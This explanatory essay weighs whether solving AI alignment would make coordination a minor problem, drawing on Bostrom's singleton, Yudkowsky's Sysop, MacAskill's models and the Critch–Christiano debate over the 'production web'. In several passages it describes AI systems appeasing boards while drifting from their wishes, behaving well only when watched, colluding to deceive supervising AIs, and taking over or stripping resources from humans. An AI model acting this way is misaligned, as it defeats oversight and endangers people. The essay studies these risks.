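# Would solving AI alignment make coordination a minor problem for the long-term future?

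## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of it concerns future superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Such a system could be very hard to correct if its goals were wrong. Some researchers therefore expect a threshold, a period after which the goals of very capable AI systems, friendly or unfriendly, largely determine what happens.

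A coordination problem is a situation in which each party acts sensibly for itself, but all end up worse off than under an agreement they could have made. Arms races and overfishing are examples. An aligned AI system tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Some people think coordination problems will matter little for the long-term future once humanity has aligned AI. One reason they give is that aligned AI may be so much better than people at finding and enforcing agreements that it solves these problems. The other is that one power with AI may become so much stronger than the others that it has no rivals left to coordinate with.

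Such views have changed what people work on. In *On saving the world*, a software engineer named Nate describes spending nearly a decade designing better systems of government. He gave this up after reading about the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research enough to fit decades of progress into a few years. He still thought that society handles coordination badly, but he judged AI the more pressing problem. His conclusion is weaker than the claim, since a less urgent problem can still be large.

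The objection is that loyal AI systems do not resolve conflicts between their owners. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, stefan.torges (2021) argues that aligning powerful AI systems does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them, in which parties fight or waste resources even though there was a deal they would all have preferred. An online essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, concludes that humanity could probably survive a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless those systems find ways to coordinate that no human has yet thought of.

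### A coordination problem in numbers

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states, A and B, each own an aligned AI that manages their defence. Each state can hold back or build new weapons. The table shows what each state gets, judged by its own values, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

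If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. Building is better for A in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Suppose each state asks its AI for advice. A's system recommends building, which is correct for A's purposes. A more intelligent system would give the same answer, because the problem comes from the payoffs rather than from a mistake by either side. An enforceable agreement would change the payoffs. If both states could bind themselves to a penalty of 2 for building, A would get 2 instead of 4 by building against a restrained B, and −1 instead of 1 by building against an armed one. Holding back would then be better in both cases. Much of the disagreement about the claim is about whether advanced AI could supply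 penalties or promises of this kind where people cannot.

### Two meanings of "alignment is solved"

The example assumed that each AI serves its own state. People also use "alignment" for the much more ambitious idea of an AI that serves humanity as a whole, and the claim means something different in each case. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the harm to others. A socially aligned system pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and keeps using it. The model is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially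 aligned because of the polarisation it causes.

The dilemma disappears if both AIs are socially aligned and try to maximise the sum of the two states' results. If B holds back, the total is 6 when A holds back and 4 when A builds. If B builds, the total is 4 when A holds back and 2 when A builds. Both systems therefore recommend holding back whatever the other state does, without a treaty or penalty.

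This outcome depended mostly on what happened before either system made a choice. Somebody had to persuade both states to hand their defence to an AI that counts the rival's losses as its own. Each state had to give up its chance of getting 4 and believe that the other's system had the same goal. The two also had to agree on how much weight to give each side's welfare. If A's welfare weighs four times as much as B's, the best outcome by that measure is the one in which A builds and B holds back (4 × 4 + 0 = 16, against 4 × 3 + 3 = 15 when both hold back). B would be unlikely to accept that weighting, so the states would be in conflict over what to tell the AI instead of over weapons.

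Korinek and Balwit treat full social alignment as a theoretical benchmark that nobody can attain in practice. They expect even partial social alignment to need outside intervention through norms, laws and markets, because the underlying problem is usually a conflict between individual and group goals. On their account, social alignment is largely a product of successful coordination. Anyone who says coordination will be easy once AI serves all of humanity is therefore assuming much of the conclusion.

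Some coordination problems would remain even then. Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from miscoordination, where agents fail despite having the same goal. Two rescue services that both want to save everyone can still send all their boats to the same side of a flooded town. Communication and shared conventions can help a good deal with miscoordination, and critics of the claim worry more about other failures. The dispute is about direct alignment, in which an aligned AI tries to do what one person, firm or state wants.

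### One power or several

With direct alignment, much depends on how many independent powers there are. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. In a multipolar world, several independent powers, each with advanced AI, persist and none can overrule the rest.

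A singleton can be a single machine or a dictator, but it can also contain many agents with different aims, as a liberal state does. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligence, a set of cultures that have converged on the same values, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and those who ignore it lose out. In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is part of why he thinks a good one is desirable.

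Bostrom's definition is broad enough that rival powers could become a singleton without any of them conquering the others, if their AI systems worked out a universal, self-enforcing code. Predicting a singleton is therefore different from predicting that one company or country will win. The definition also doesn't require a singleton to be good. Bostrom warns that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, since no outside competitor remains to overtake it or to serve as a model for reform.

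### Before and after the threshold

Coordination also matters before the threshold. Developers who fear a rival will get there first may cut safety tests short, even if they know how to align a system given enough time. Agreements to slow down or share safety results would make a good outcome more likely, and a supporter of the claim can accept all this. The claim is only about the coordination that people and their AI systems will need after the threshold to avoid war, divide resources in space and keep long-lasting bargains.

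Some agreements are negotiated before the threshold but bring their benefits after it. For example, two governments might sign a treaty today on how to share the resources of other planets once AI makes them reachable. Such treaties bear on the claim. If they turn out to be necessary, and possible only in advance, then coordination still determines how good the future is, even if nobody has to negotiate anything after the threshold.

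### What would make coordination a "minor bottleneck"

A small model makes the claim easier to test. Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds, and let *k* be the share of the achievable value that people and their successors keep afterwards. If futures with misaligned AI count as zero, the expected value of the future (the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) is

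a × k + (1 − a) × 0 = a × k.

The model closely resembles one in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's model multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future given survival. It treats any event that essentially guarantees a future worth close to nothing as "not surviving", so the term covers AI takeover and engineered pandemics as well as extinction. The chance *a* used here covers only alignment.

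Take *a* = 0.5 and compare a world that coordinates well afterwards with one that does not.

| | Starting value | Gain from raising a by 0.1 | Gain from raising k by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| k = 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

When *k* is 0.9, an increase in alignment is worth almost twice as much as an equal increase in later coordination. When *k* is 0.3, the increase in coordination is worth more. In general, a small increase in *a* is worth *k* times its size, and an equal increase in *k* is worth *a* times its size, so raising the lower number helps more.

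The size of the whole remaining problem matters too. With *k* at 0.9, complete success in coordination would add 0.05 and complete success in alignment would add 0.45, nine times as much. Coordination can reasonably be called a "minor bottleneck" when complete success in it would add little compared with complete success in alignment. With *k* at 0.3, coordination would add 0.35 and alignment 0.15, making coordination the larger problem.

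MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, runs the same calculation with numbers close to his own views, an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value, while removing every shortfall in quality would add 72%. These figures do not by themselves count against the claim, because the 10% reflects everything that could make a surviving civilisation disappointing, including sincere and universal agreement on the wrong values. A world dictatorship, for example, might have no coordination problem at the top and still lose nearly all of the future's value. To test the claim, *k* should count only the losses that come from failed coordination. Other losses, if they do not depend on *a* or *k*, shrink every figure in the table by the same factor, so they do not change the comparison.

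Once humanity has crossed the threshold successfully, *a* is 1 and the expected value is *k*. The relative importance of alignment and coordination is then no longer in question, and the claim becomes a forecast that *k* will be near 1 whatever we do now. It needs support both for the high value of *k* and for the idea that our present actions won't change it much. Someone might think that *k* will be near 1 only because governments act in good time, which makes present work on coordination valuable. Someone else who expects a *k* of 0.3 and sees no way to change it would also leave coordination alone, but because the work seems hopeless, and would be rejecting the claim.

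### Where the model is too simple

The table treats *a* and *k* as independent, but they may well be connected. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists several ways in which success at making one system serve one person could do harm. Competing developers who trust their control methods might be more willing to deploy, which would worsen an unsafe race and lower *a*. Wide deployment without attention to how the systems of many people interact could destabilise society and lower *k*. But institutions that are good at reaching agreements before the threshold could plausibly raise both numbers.

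The value of alignment work also depends on which worlds it rescues. MacAskill points out that a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one; the badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Before anyone intervenes, the expected value given survival is 10%. But someone who learns that their intervention averted a catastrophe should be 95% confident that they live in the badly run world, and the future they saved has an expected value of only 1.9%. In the terms of the table, suppose *k* averages 0.9 overall but only 0.4 in the worlds that extra alignment work rescues. Raising *a* by 0.1 then adds 0.04 instead of 0.09, less than the 0.05 from raising *k*.

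The numbers are invented, and Forethought accepts that the correlation could run the other way. For example, if algorithms can be improved a great deal, AI may advance faster and more dangerously, but each unit of computing power may also eventually yield more value. Forethought finds the pessimistic correlation more convincing but calls the matter debatable.

Assigning zero value to misaligned futures is also a simplification. Forethought notes that on many moral views, a future under misaligned AI would very probably not have a value of exactly zero. The model also requires *k* to be positive. If aligned AI systems fought wars that left the world worse than an empty one, raising *a* alone could do harm.

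Equal steps may also take different amounts of effort. A single company or foundation can pay for alignment research, whereas a rule for dividing up space needs the consent of others, often of other governments. Forethought guesses that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel. It describes tractability as its least certain estimate. Even a modest difference in effort can change which kind of work adds more. In the case with *k* = 0.3, if a step in *k* takes twice as much effort as a step in *a*, the same effort adds 0.025 through coordination and 0.03 through alignment, which puts alignment ahead again.

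## The case that coordination becomes a minor problem

People give three arguments that solving alignment would make coordination a minor problem. In the singleton argument, a single authority ends rivalry at the top of the world order. In the deferral argument, aligned superintelligence solves every problem except alignment itself. In the gradual argument, many rival powers may persist, but they get steadily better at making and keeping deals.

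### The singleton argument

1. Coordination fails when independent parties have nobody above them who can hold them to an agreement.
2. A singleton can hold everyone in its domain to common rules, and will use that power to prevent costly rivalry.
3. Aligned AI will lead to a singleton before rivalry has done most of its damage.

Therefore coordination failures will cost the long-term future little.

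In the earlier example of states A and B, a singleton could impose the penalty for building weapons without the consent of either.

Bostrom lists four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are costly even when they never end in war. A race to colonise space could burn up resources that everyone might have shared. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, this happens when there is no singleton. One state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. Evolutionary pressure might lead civilisation to a terrible outcome, and a singleton could prevent this by changing which traits help individuals to survive and multiply.

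The decisive lead fits awkwardly on the list, because the group that gains it might itself become the singleton. Bostrom answers that a singleton created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. But if rival powers have to create that singleton together, they must first solve a large coordination problem.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect a singleton. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now have international institutions above them. Better surveillance, lie detection and communication could make central control easier, although cryptography could make some forms of it harder. A power with a breakthrough in AI could use its lead to stop others from catching up. A disaster might also increase support for a singleton, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Once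 formed, a singleton might last forever if its security technology could suppress every internal challenge.

Bostrom calls the question open but thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. By his definition, even a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. The argument requires a singleton to form before rivals spread through space, because one that formed later would come too late to prevent any fighting or waste that had already occurred.

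Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, described a much faster route. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) hoped for a "Transition Guide", a Friendly AI whose influence on the world would differ in kind from that of any group of humans. It would have to decide whether to use its power at all, and how much of the future anyone should decide. A more ambitious version was the "Sysop", short for system operator. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post about a talk Yudkowsky gave around 2001, describes the Sysop as a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and stop rogue AIs.

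Yudkowsky expected one system to get so far ahead because AI could improve itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions in a debate with Hanson, he writes that an AI that reaches a certain level will be able to keep improving itself, and that its abilities will then increase vastly. He adds that the argument would still work if this took two years instead of a week. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping such a project secure for two years might be difficult but was hardly unheard of. If the process takes two years, then, a singleton will emerge only if rivals fail to notice the project or fail to stop it.

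Both writers allow that a singleton could leave people to run their own lives. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that people would barely notice, because it would do little more than guarantee security. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes agreed. He thought the result should be a small set of universal rules that people could learn and understand. This AI would be socially aligned, since it would answer to humanity and not to its programmers.

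Yudkowsky's plan was partly meant to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first system. If every careful project would build an AI that served everyone's considered wishes, it would matter less which project finished first. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether such projects would still find something to fight over. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that the theory discounted politics before the singularity, the arrival of AI more intelligent than humans. Hanson warned that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war, however generous its goals. Yudkowsky compared his plan to voluntarily dividing a pie equally, which is morally different from seizing all of it. That is a reasonable defence of the plan's fairness, but a government that expects to lose its power may attack a fair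 plan too. Bostrom also warns that creating a singleton by force could be harmful and risky when its opponents are strong.

This argument depends on the premise that one power will become dominant. Early writers often assumed this. The draft of a book called *Ethics and Superintelligence*, for example, plans its central chapters around the goals of a single superintelligence, which it calls "the singleton". The argument does not require the singleton to be good, since a bad one could also end rivalry between great powers.

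### The deferral argument

Someone with no opinion about singletons might still think that only alignment needs work today. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe an all-or-nothing view that they say is common among people who expect superintelligence. They don't hold this view, but they present the argument for leaving other problems until later so that they can respond to it. With one unstated premise added, the argument is as follows.

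1. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and earlier work on other problems will make no difference.
2. If superintelligence is aligned, people can use it to solve those problems.
3. Waiting until then costs little.

Therefore people should work on alignment now and leave everything else, including coordination, until later.

The argument depends on an unstated premise that problems can wait until aligned superintelligence is able to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arise, and some opportunities will close, before then.

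They accept the argument for deferral in many other cases. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value, because AI will soon find far more. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late in the intelligence explosion. Their disagreement with supporters of deferral is therefore about which problems to defer.

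The earlier model, in which *a* is the chance that alignment succeeds and *k* is the share of achievable value that survives coordination failures, can show how much value might be lost by waiting to work on coordination. If *a* is again 0.5, and *k* would be 0.9 without early work on coordination and 0.92 with it, that work adds 0.01, while raising *a* by 0.1 adds 0.09. But if waiting means missing important chances, *k* might be 0.6 without early work and 0.9 with it. The early work would then add 0.15, while raising *a* by 0.1 would add only 0.06. Supporters of deferral therefore have to believe that the true values of *k* are like those in the first example.

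Yudkowsky's 2004 paper comes closest to defending this position. He argues that without a technical solution to Friendly AI, the designer's wishes will have no effect on the outcome. He compares debates about what the AI should do to planning a victory party before there is any prospect of winning. He also wants the first system to find out what solution humanity wants, so that the programmers needn't settle it themselves. These claims closely match the two halves of the deferral argument.

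But Yudkowsky also writes that people can fail on the last step as easily as on the first, and that most successful revolutions go wrong at the point where the winners have to be nice. He considers choosing a good task for the AI a life-or-death problem, although not the most urgent one. He would leave the answers to superintelligence but design the procedure for finding them in advance. He later urged a global ban on superintelligence, which would require a great deal of coordination between governments before superintelligence arrives.

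Bostrom made an earlier, more modest version of this argument in a 2002 passage that appears in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*. He argued that it was desirable to get superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks. It could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the invention of harmful self-copying nanomachines and the development of defences against them. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This is a reason to prefer developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but it does not imply that every other problem can wait. Bostrom was also discussing a broad range of threats and gave no special attention to bargains between rival powers.

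It is also less certain that people can use aligned superintelligence to solve their problems when its owners are rivals. A superintelligence that serves state A could work out an excellent treaty with state B and then advise A to break it. Deferral works in a multipolar world only if the owners want a settlement and their AI systems can ensure that it holds.

### The gradual argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that coordination would improve without a singleton to impose it. He expected there to be many superintelligent systems and thought a single one was unlikely to take over. He thought societies would get better at making and enforcing deals, agreeing on the likely consequences of a conflict, and understanding each other's situations. He also thought that violent conflict had declined over history, though in a race with the growing technical capacity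 for destruction, and said he would happily bet on a further decline over the long run.

1. Powers that lose by fighting have a lasting reason to improve the ways they make, check and enforce deals.
2. These methods get better over time, and AI will speed up the improvement.
3. The improvement will outpace both the growth of destructive technology and the invention of new ways to cheat.

Therefore conflicts between powers will cost the long-term future less and less.

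MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways AI might help with coordination, although they reject the view that everything depends on alignment. Sometimes a good deal fails because one side would have to reveal a secret that weakens its position. Each side could give its secrets to an AI delegate, and the delegates could negotiate in private, report the agreed deal and delete everything else. In other cases both sides want an agreement but cannot enforce it. All major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, for instance, but violations are very hard to detect. A "treaty bot", an AI belonging to neither side, might verify and enforce the terms.

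Christiano's own example was automated arms inspection. Suppose the two states agree on a penalty of 2 for building weapons, which applies only if inspectors catch the violation, with probability *p*. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and an average of 4 − 2*p* by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and an average of 1 − 2*p* by building. In both cases, A does better by holding back if *p* is above 0.5. With a penalty of 4, *p* only has to be above 0.25. Inspection can therefore be imperfect, but somebody must be able to enforce the penalty.

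A critic of Christiano's argument replied that technology also improves hiding. Inspectors in the 1970s could count intercontinental missiles, but cyberweapons are much harder to detect, and a state's intentions are harder still. The critic added that arms races can continue even when everyone understands how bad a war would be. Christiano conceded this last point, but still expected technological progress to help inspection and treaty enforcement more than hiding. In the example, his view amounts to a forecast that *p* will rise. He gave no figures to support it, and the history of missile inspections doesn't settle whether it holds for cyberweapons.

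He also accepted that some coordination problems would keep getting harder and that people would have to get better at solving them. He wrote that humanity cannot go through a cold war every century with increasingly powerful weapons. Arithmetic supports this. If every century carries a 10% risk of a war that ends civilisation, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 35%, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 0.5%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. Even a small constant risk almost guarantees disaster eventually, so the risk has to keep falling, and fairly quickly.

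The gradual argument therefore depends on the premise that deal-making will outpace destruction and cheating. Bostrom's four problems remain possible in this world because no authority exists to forbid them. The powers have to handle each by agreement, perhaps with help from AI systems that merge their goals.

Christiano's conclusion was also milder than the claim that coordination is a minor problem, since he thought it plausible that some projects to improve peace and coordination would do more good than alignment work. Someone can expect conflict to decline in the long run and still want to reduce it sooner, particularly if one early war could do permanent damage.

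### When each argument fails

Strong evidence that several powers will persist would defeat the singleton argument. It would not affect the gradual argument, because Christiano already expected that outcome. The deferral argument could also hold if the powers' AI systems could help them settle their disputes after the threshold.

The gradual argument has the opposite weakness. If hiding weapons becomes much easier than finding them, rival powers may stop trusting their treaties, even after long practice at making them. This might make a singleton more likely. Bostrom expects support for one to grow as people come to see coordination failures as more dangerous, and a power with a large enough lead might impose one without that support.

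Deferring coordination until after superintelligence arrives fails if a valuable agreement is possible only before then. A singleton could still end rivalry afterwards, even if it shared the benefits less fairly than the missed agreement would have. Gradual improvement could also continue, but it might come too late to undo a bad division of resources in space.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance that a singleton ends serious rivalry and, if that doesn't happen, a 50% chance that improved deal-making does. The chance that coordination becomes a minor problem is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. Lowering the chance of a singleton to 10% reduces the total to 55%, if the other estimate stays the same. It might not, because the conditions that prevent a singleton could also affect deal-making. For example, powers with secure defences might fear each other less and find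 it easier to agree.

The claim is much weaker if several powers persist, their weapons improve faster than their inspections, and the treaties needed to protect them had to be made before superintelligence. All three arguments then fail, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

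## The case that aligned AI systems could still fail together

Critics of the claim argue that if several powers persist and each has AI that does what that power wants, these systems could together produce an outcome that none of the powers chose. The best-known version of the argument is a story about automated companies, which led to a long dispute about whether its AI systems are aligned.

### The production web

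*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how humanity could die out because of AI without any single person or machine being the cause. Critch calls the group of companies at the centre of his story the "production web".

The story begins when researchers publish a new method that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them, and it takes over jobs at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind.

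The most automated companies negotiate faster and more inventively than the rest, so they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join up with robotic manufacturers, and together they can operate without outside input. One of them develops software that improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

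People do well at first because goods become very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Lawsuits fail because antitrust law is based on consumer welfare, and consumers have more than ever. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the factories and cannot shut them down. The companies, which no longer need to please anyone, gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans cannot survive.

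Critch then changes the details of the story but keeps the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

Critch calls what these versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", a process among many agents that tends to play out regardless of which agent performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. A contributor to the concept, tkgilbert, explained that roles such as producer and consumer account for the result better than the choices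 of particular firms.

Competitive pressure keeps the production web going, because faster producers displace slower ones whoever they are. Aligning or closing one company may achieve little if another takes over its role. Critch recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure. He thinks some competitive processes like this are useful, such as private regulators competing to find better ways of controlling AI risks.

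He also tells a shorter story in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises all-out retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. It makes no difference whether machines retaliate automatically or human officers follow standing orders, because either way each country is answering a major threat with another major threat. Better detectors would make the accident less likely but leave the threats in place.

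### Delegation with more than one owner

Critch had made the general argument a year earlier in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, written with David Krueger. They classify the ways people hand decisions to AI by the number of people and the number of systems. In "single/single" delegation, one person or organisation relies on one system, as with a personal assistant. One company might also run a fleet of delivery robots, or the members of a city council might share one planning system. In "multi/multi" delegation, many parties each rely on their own systems, as when rival companies all use automated negotiators.

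Completely solving the personal assistant case would leave questions open in the other cases. The council members may disagree about what to ask for, and the negotiators may fail to reach a deal that would suit all the companies. Critch also expects companies to work hard on single/single delegation without encouragement, since customers want products that do what they ask. He therefore thinks an additional researcher worried about extinction would usually do more good by studying the cases with many parties.

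This classification shows that the problems are different, but not that the later ones would still be hard for people who had solved the first. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion of Critch's story that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate better. She added that an uncooperative system would have a reason to turn itself into a cooperative one if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She thought more research was needed, but found it plausible that solving single/single alignment would be enough.

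### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who expects coordination to improve gradually, agreed with Critch that the world would be better if people could reach more deals, and that AI might make cooperation easier or harder. But he thought that good single/single alignment would basically prevent the disasters in the stories.

Christiano's main question was why a company would aim to maximise production if its AI served the shareholders. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but not what they do with the proceeds. An aligned company could automate fully, join the trading network, produce as efficiently as any other and still hand its profits to its owners. Critch had written that the companies' true objectives were large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the early days for productive business practices. Christiano took this as a direct statement that the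 companies were misaligned.

The ending puzzled him for the same reason. If oxygen is running short, an aligned system should work as hard to secure oxygen as it does to secure electricity for a factory. An aligned chief executive should also tell the board what is happening and ask for help, since the outcome would be terrible for the company too. The story works only if the systems know about actions that would be much better for their owners and decline to take them.

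Christiano also doubted that companies would have to abandon human interests to survive. He roughly estimated that if the average owner saves 99% of income and one owner saves only 95%, that owner's share falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000 times larger. The fall is smaller in a simple model where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate. In that model, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so the share falls by about 31%. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a small part of such an economy, and Christiano thought this competitive disadvantage was too small to push humanity aside.

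He granted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Competition could still do serious harm through wars or a race for resources in space without secure property rights, and he wanted to discuss treaties that might prevent this. But he expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among humans. He therefore favoured research on cooperation problems among existing people and institutions more than most experiments with groups of learning programs.

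### Why boards might approve risky delegation

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A system that matches its owner's wishes almost perfectly on each decision can still go badly wrong over a million decisions. In his scenario, the board of an automated company at first meets regularly with the AI chief executive to correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

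An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Two companies, A and B, earn 10 each when both hold review meetings. A company that drops the meetings takes 4 from a rival that keeps them, but its looser control over its AI costs its owners *c*.

| | B keeps reviews | B drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps reviews | 10, 10 | 6, 14 − c |
| A drops reviews | 14 − c, 6 | 10 − c, 10 − c |

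If *c* is below 4, each company does better by dropping reviews, whatever the other does. When *c* is 3, both companies drop them and earn 7 instead of 10, as Critch predicts. If better alignment reduces *c* to 0.5, both still drop them but earn 9.5. If *c* is 9, neither company has a reason to drop them.

Competition alone therefore makes these owners lose less than 4 out of 10 at each step. It can still ruin them if they misjudge *c*, for example by expecting 3 when the truth is 9, or if they make the same choice many times and the small losses add up. A well-aligned adviser would reduce both dangers, because it would estimate *c* honestly and tell the owners how much they had lost so far. The adviser offers much less protection when the loss falls on outsiders. If dropping reviews makes the owners lose 1 and the public lose 20, the owners will still want to do it, and their AI will help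 them.

The same goes for harms that owners suffer elsewhere in their lives. One participant in the discussion noted that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the society its shareholders live in, or by ruining another company whose shares they also own. A system that maximises share value can therefore harm every shareholder.

Christiano did not accept that the AI executive in Critch's reply was well aligned. He wrote that alignment research tries to avert systems like this, and gave two central examples: a system that keeps the board content while drifting from what the board really wants, and one that behaves well only when somebody can check. Critch was willing to call the companies misaligned, but he still blamed the failed bargain between the boards. Each board had approved the loss of control because its rivals were doing the same.

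### What the exchange settled

By the end, Critch described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which people could solve only by being good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said they broadly agreed and that progress on either would help. They disagreed about how much of an advantage a company gains by neglecting human values, and about whether companies would wait for reliable systems before using them. Critch expected companies to accept any system reliable enough to give them an edge, which is a lower standard than being safe for the world.

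They also left open whether anyone could stop the process once the danger was clear. Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that governments could, since major powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming disaster, a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and a group that small could bargain with each other. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also said this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

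Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into losing control of their technology this century, and that humanity would die out as a result. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. These were personal estimates that neither he nor Shulman could test.

The war story is harder to blame on misalignment. In one participant's version, leaders hand military decisions to loyal systems that are bad at this task, trusting them because they perform well at others. The systems recommend automatic threats in good faith, and a conflict starts that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast such a risk. That seems likely for a superintelligence, but less certain for the systems that armies might adopt before one exists.

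As Christiano reads it, the production web is mostly an example of low *a* (the chance that alignment succeeds) in the earlier model, because competing companies deploy systems that they have not properly aligned. This is a good reason to want coordination before the threshold, and supporters of the claim can accept it. Wars between loyal systems, and harms that owners impose on outsiders, are better evidence for a low *k* (the share of value that survives coordination failures).

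### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as a third way groups of AI systems can fail, besides miscoordination and conflict. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, such as when pricing programs keep prices high. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. By this definition, overfishing is a conflict even if nobody fights.

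More capable AI would affect miscoordination, conflict and collusion differently. Hammond and colleagues illustrated miscoordination by training one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and a brief message about which way to move would probably have been enough. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because the agents' own goals lead them away from the result people want.

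AI systems might solve coordination problems by making better deals, but the same skill could help them collude at the public's expense. Some safety methods use one AI to supervise another, and these fail if the two cooperate to deceive the people relying on them.

Hammond and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives may end up producing arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". They cite five earlier works for this but give no worked example alongside it. One of the five, Critch and Krueger's report, argues largely from scenarios and classifications. Another, by David Manheim, surveys ways groups of AI systems can fail when they optimise too hard. Neither kind of work can establish how often such disasters would happen.

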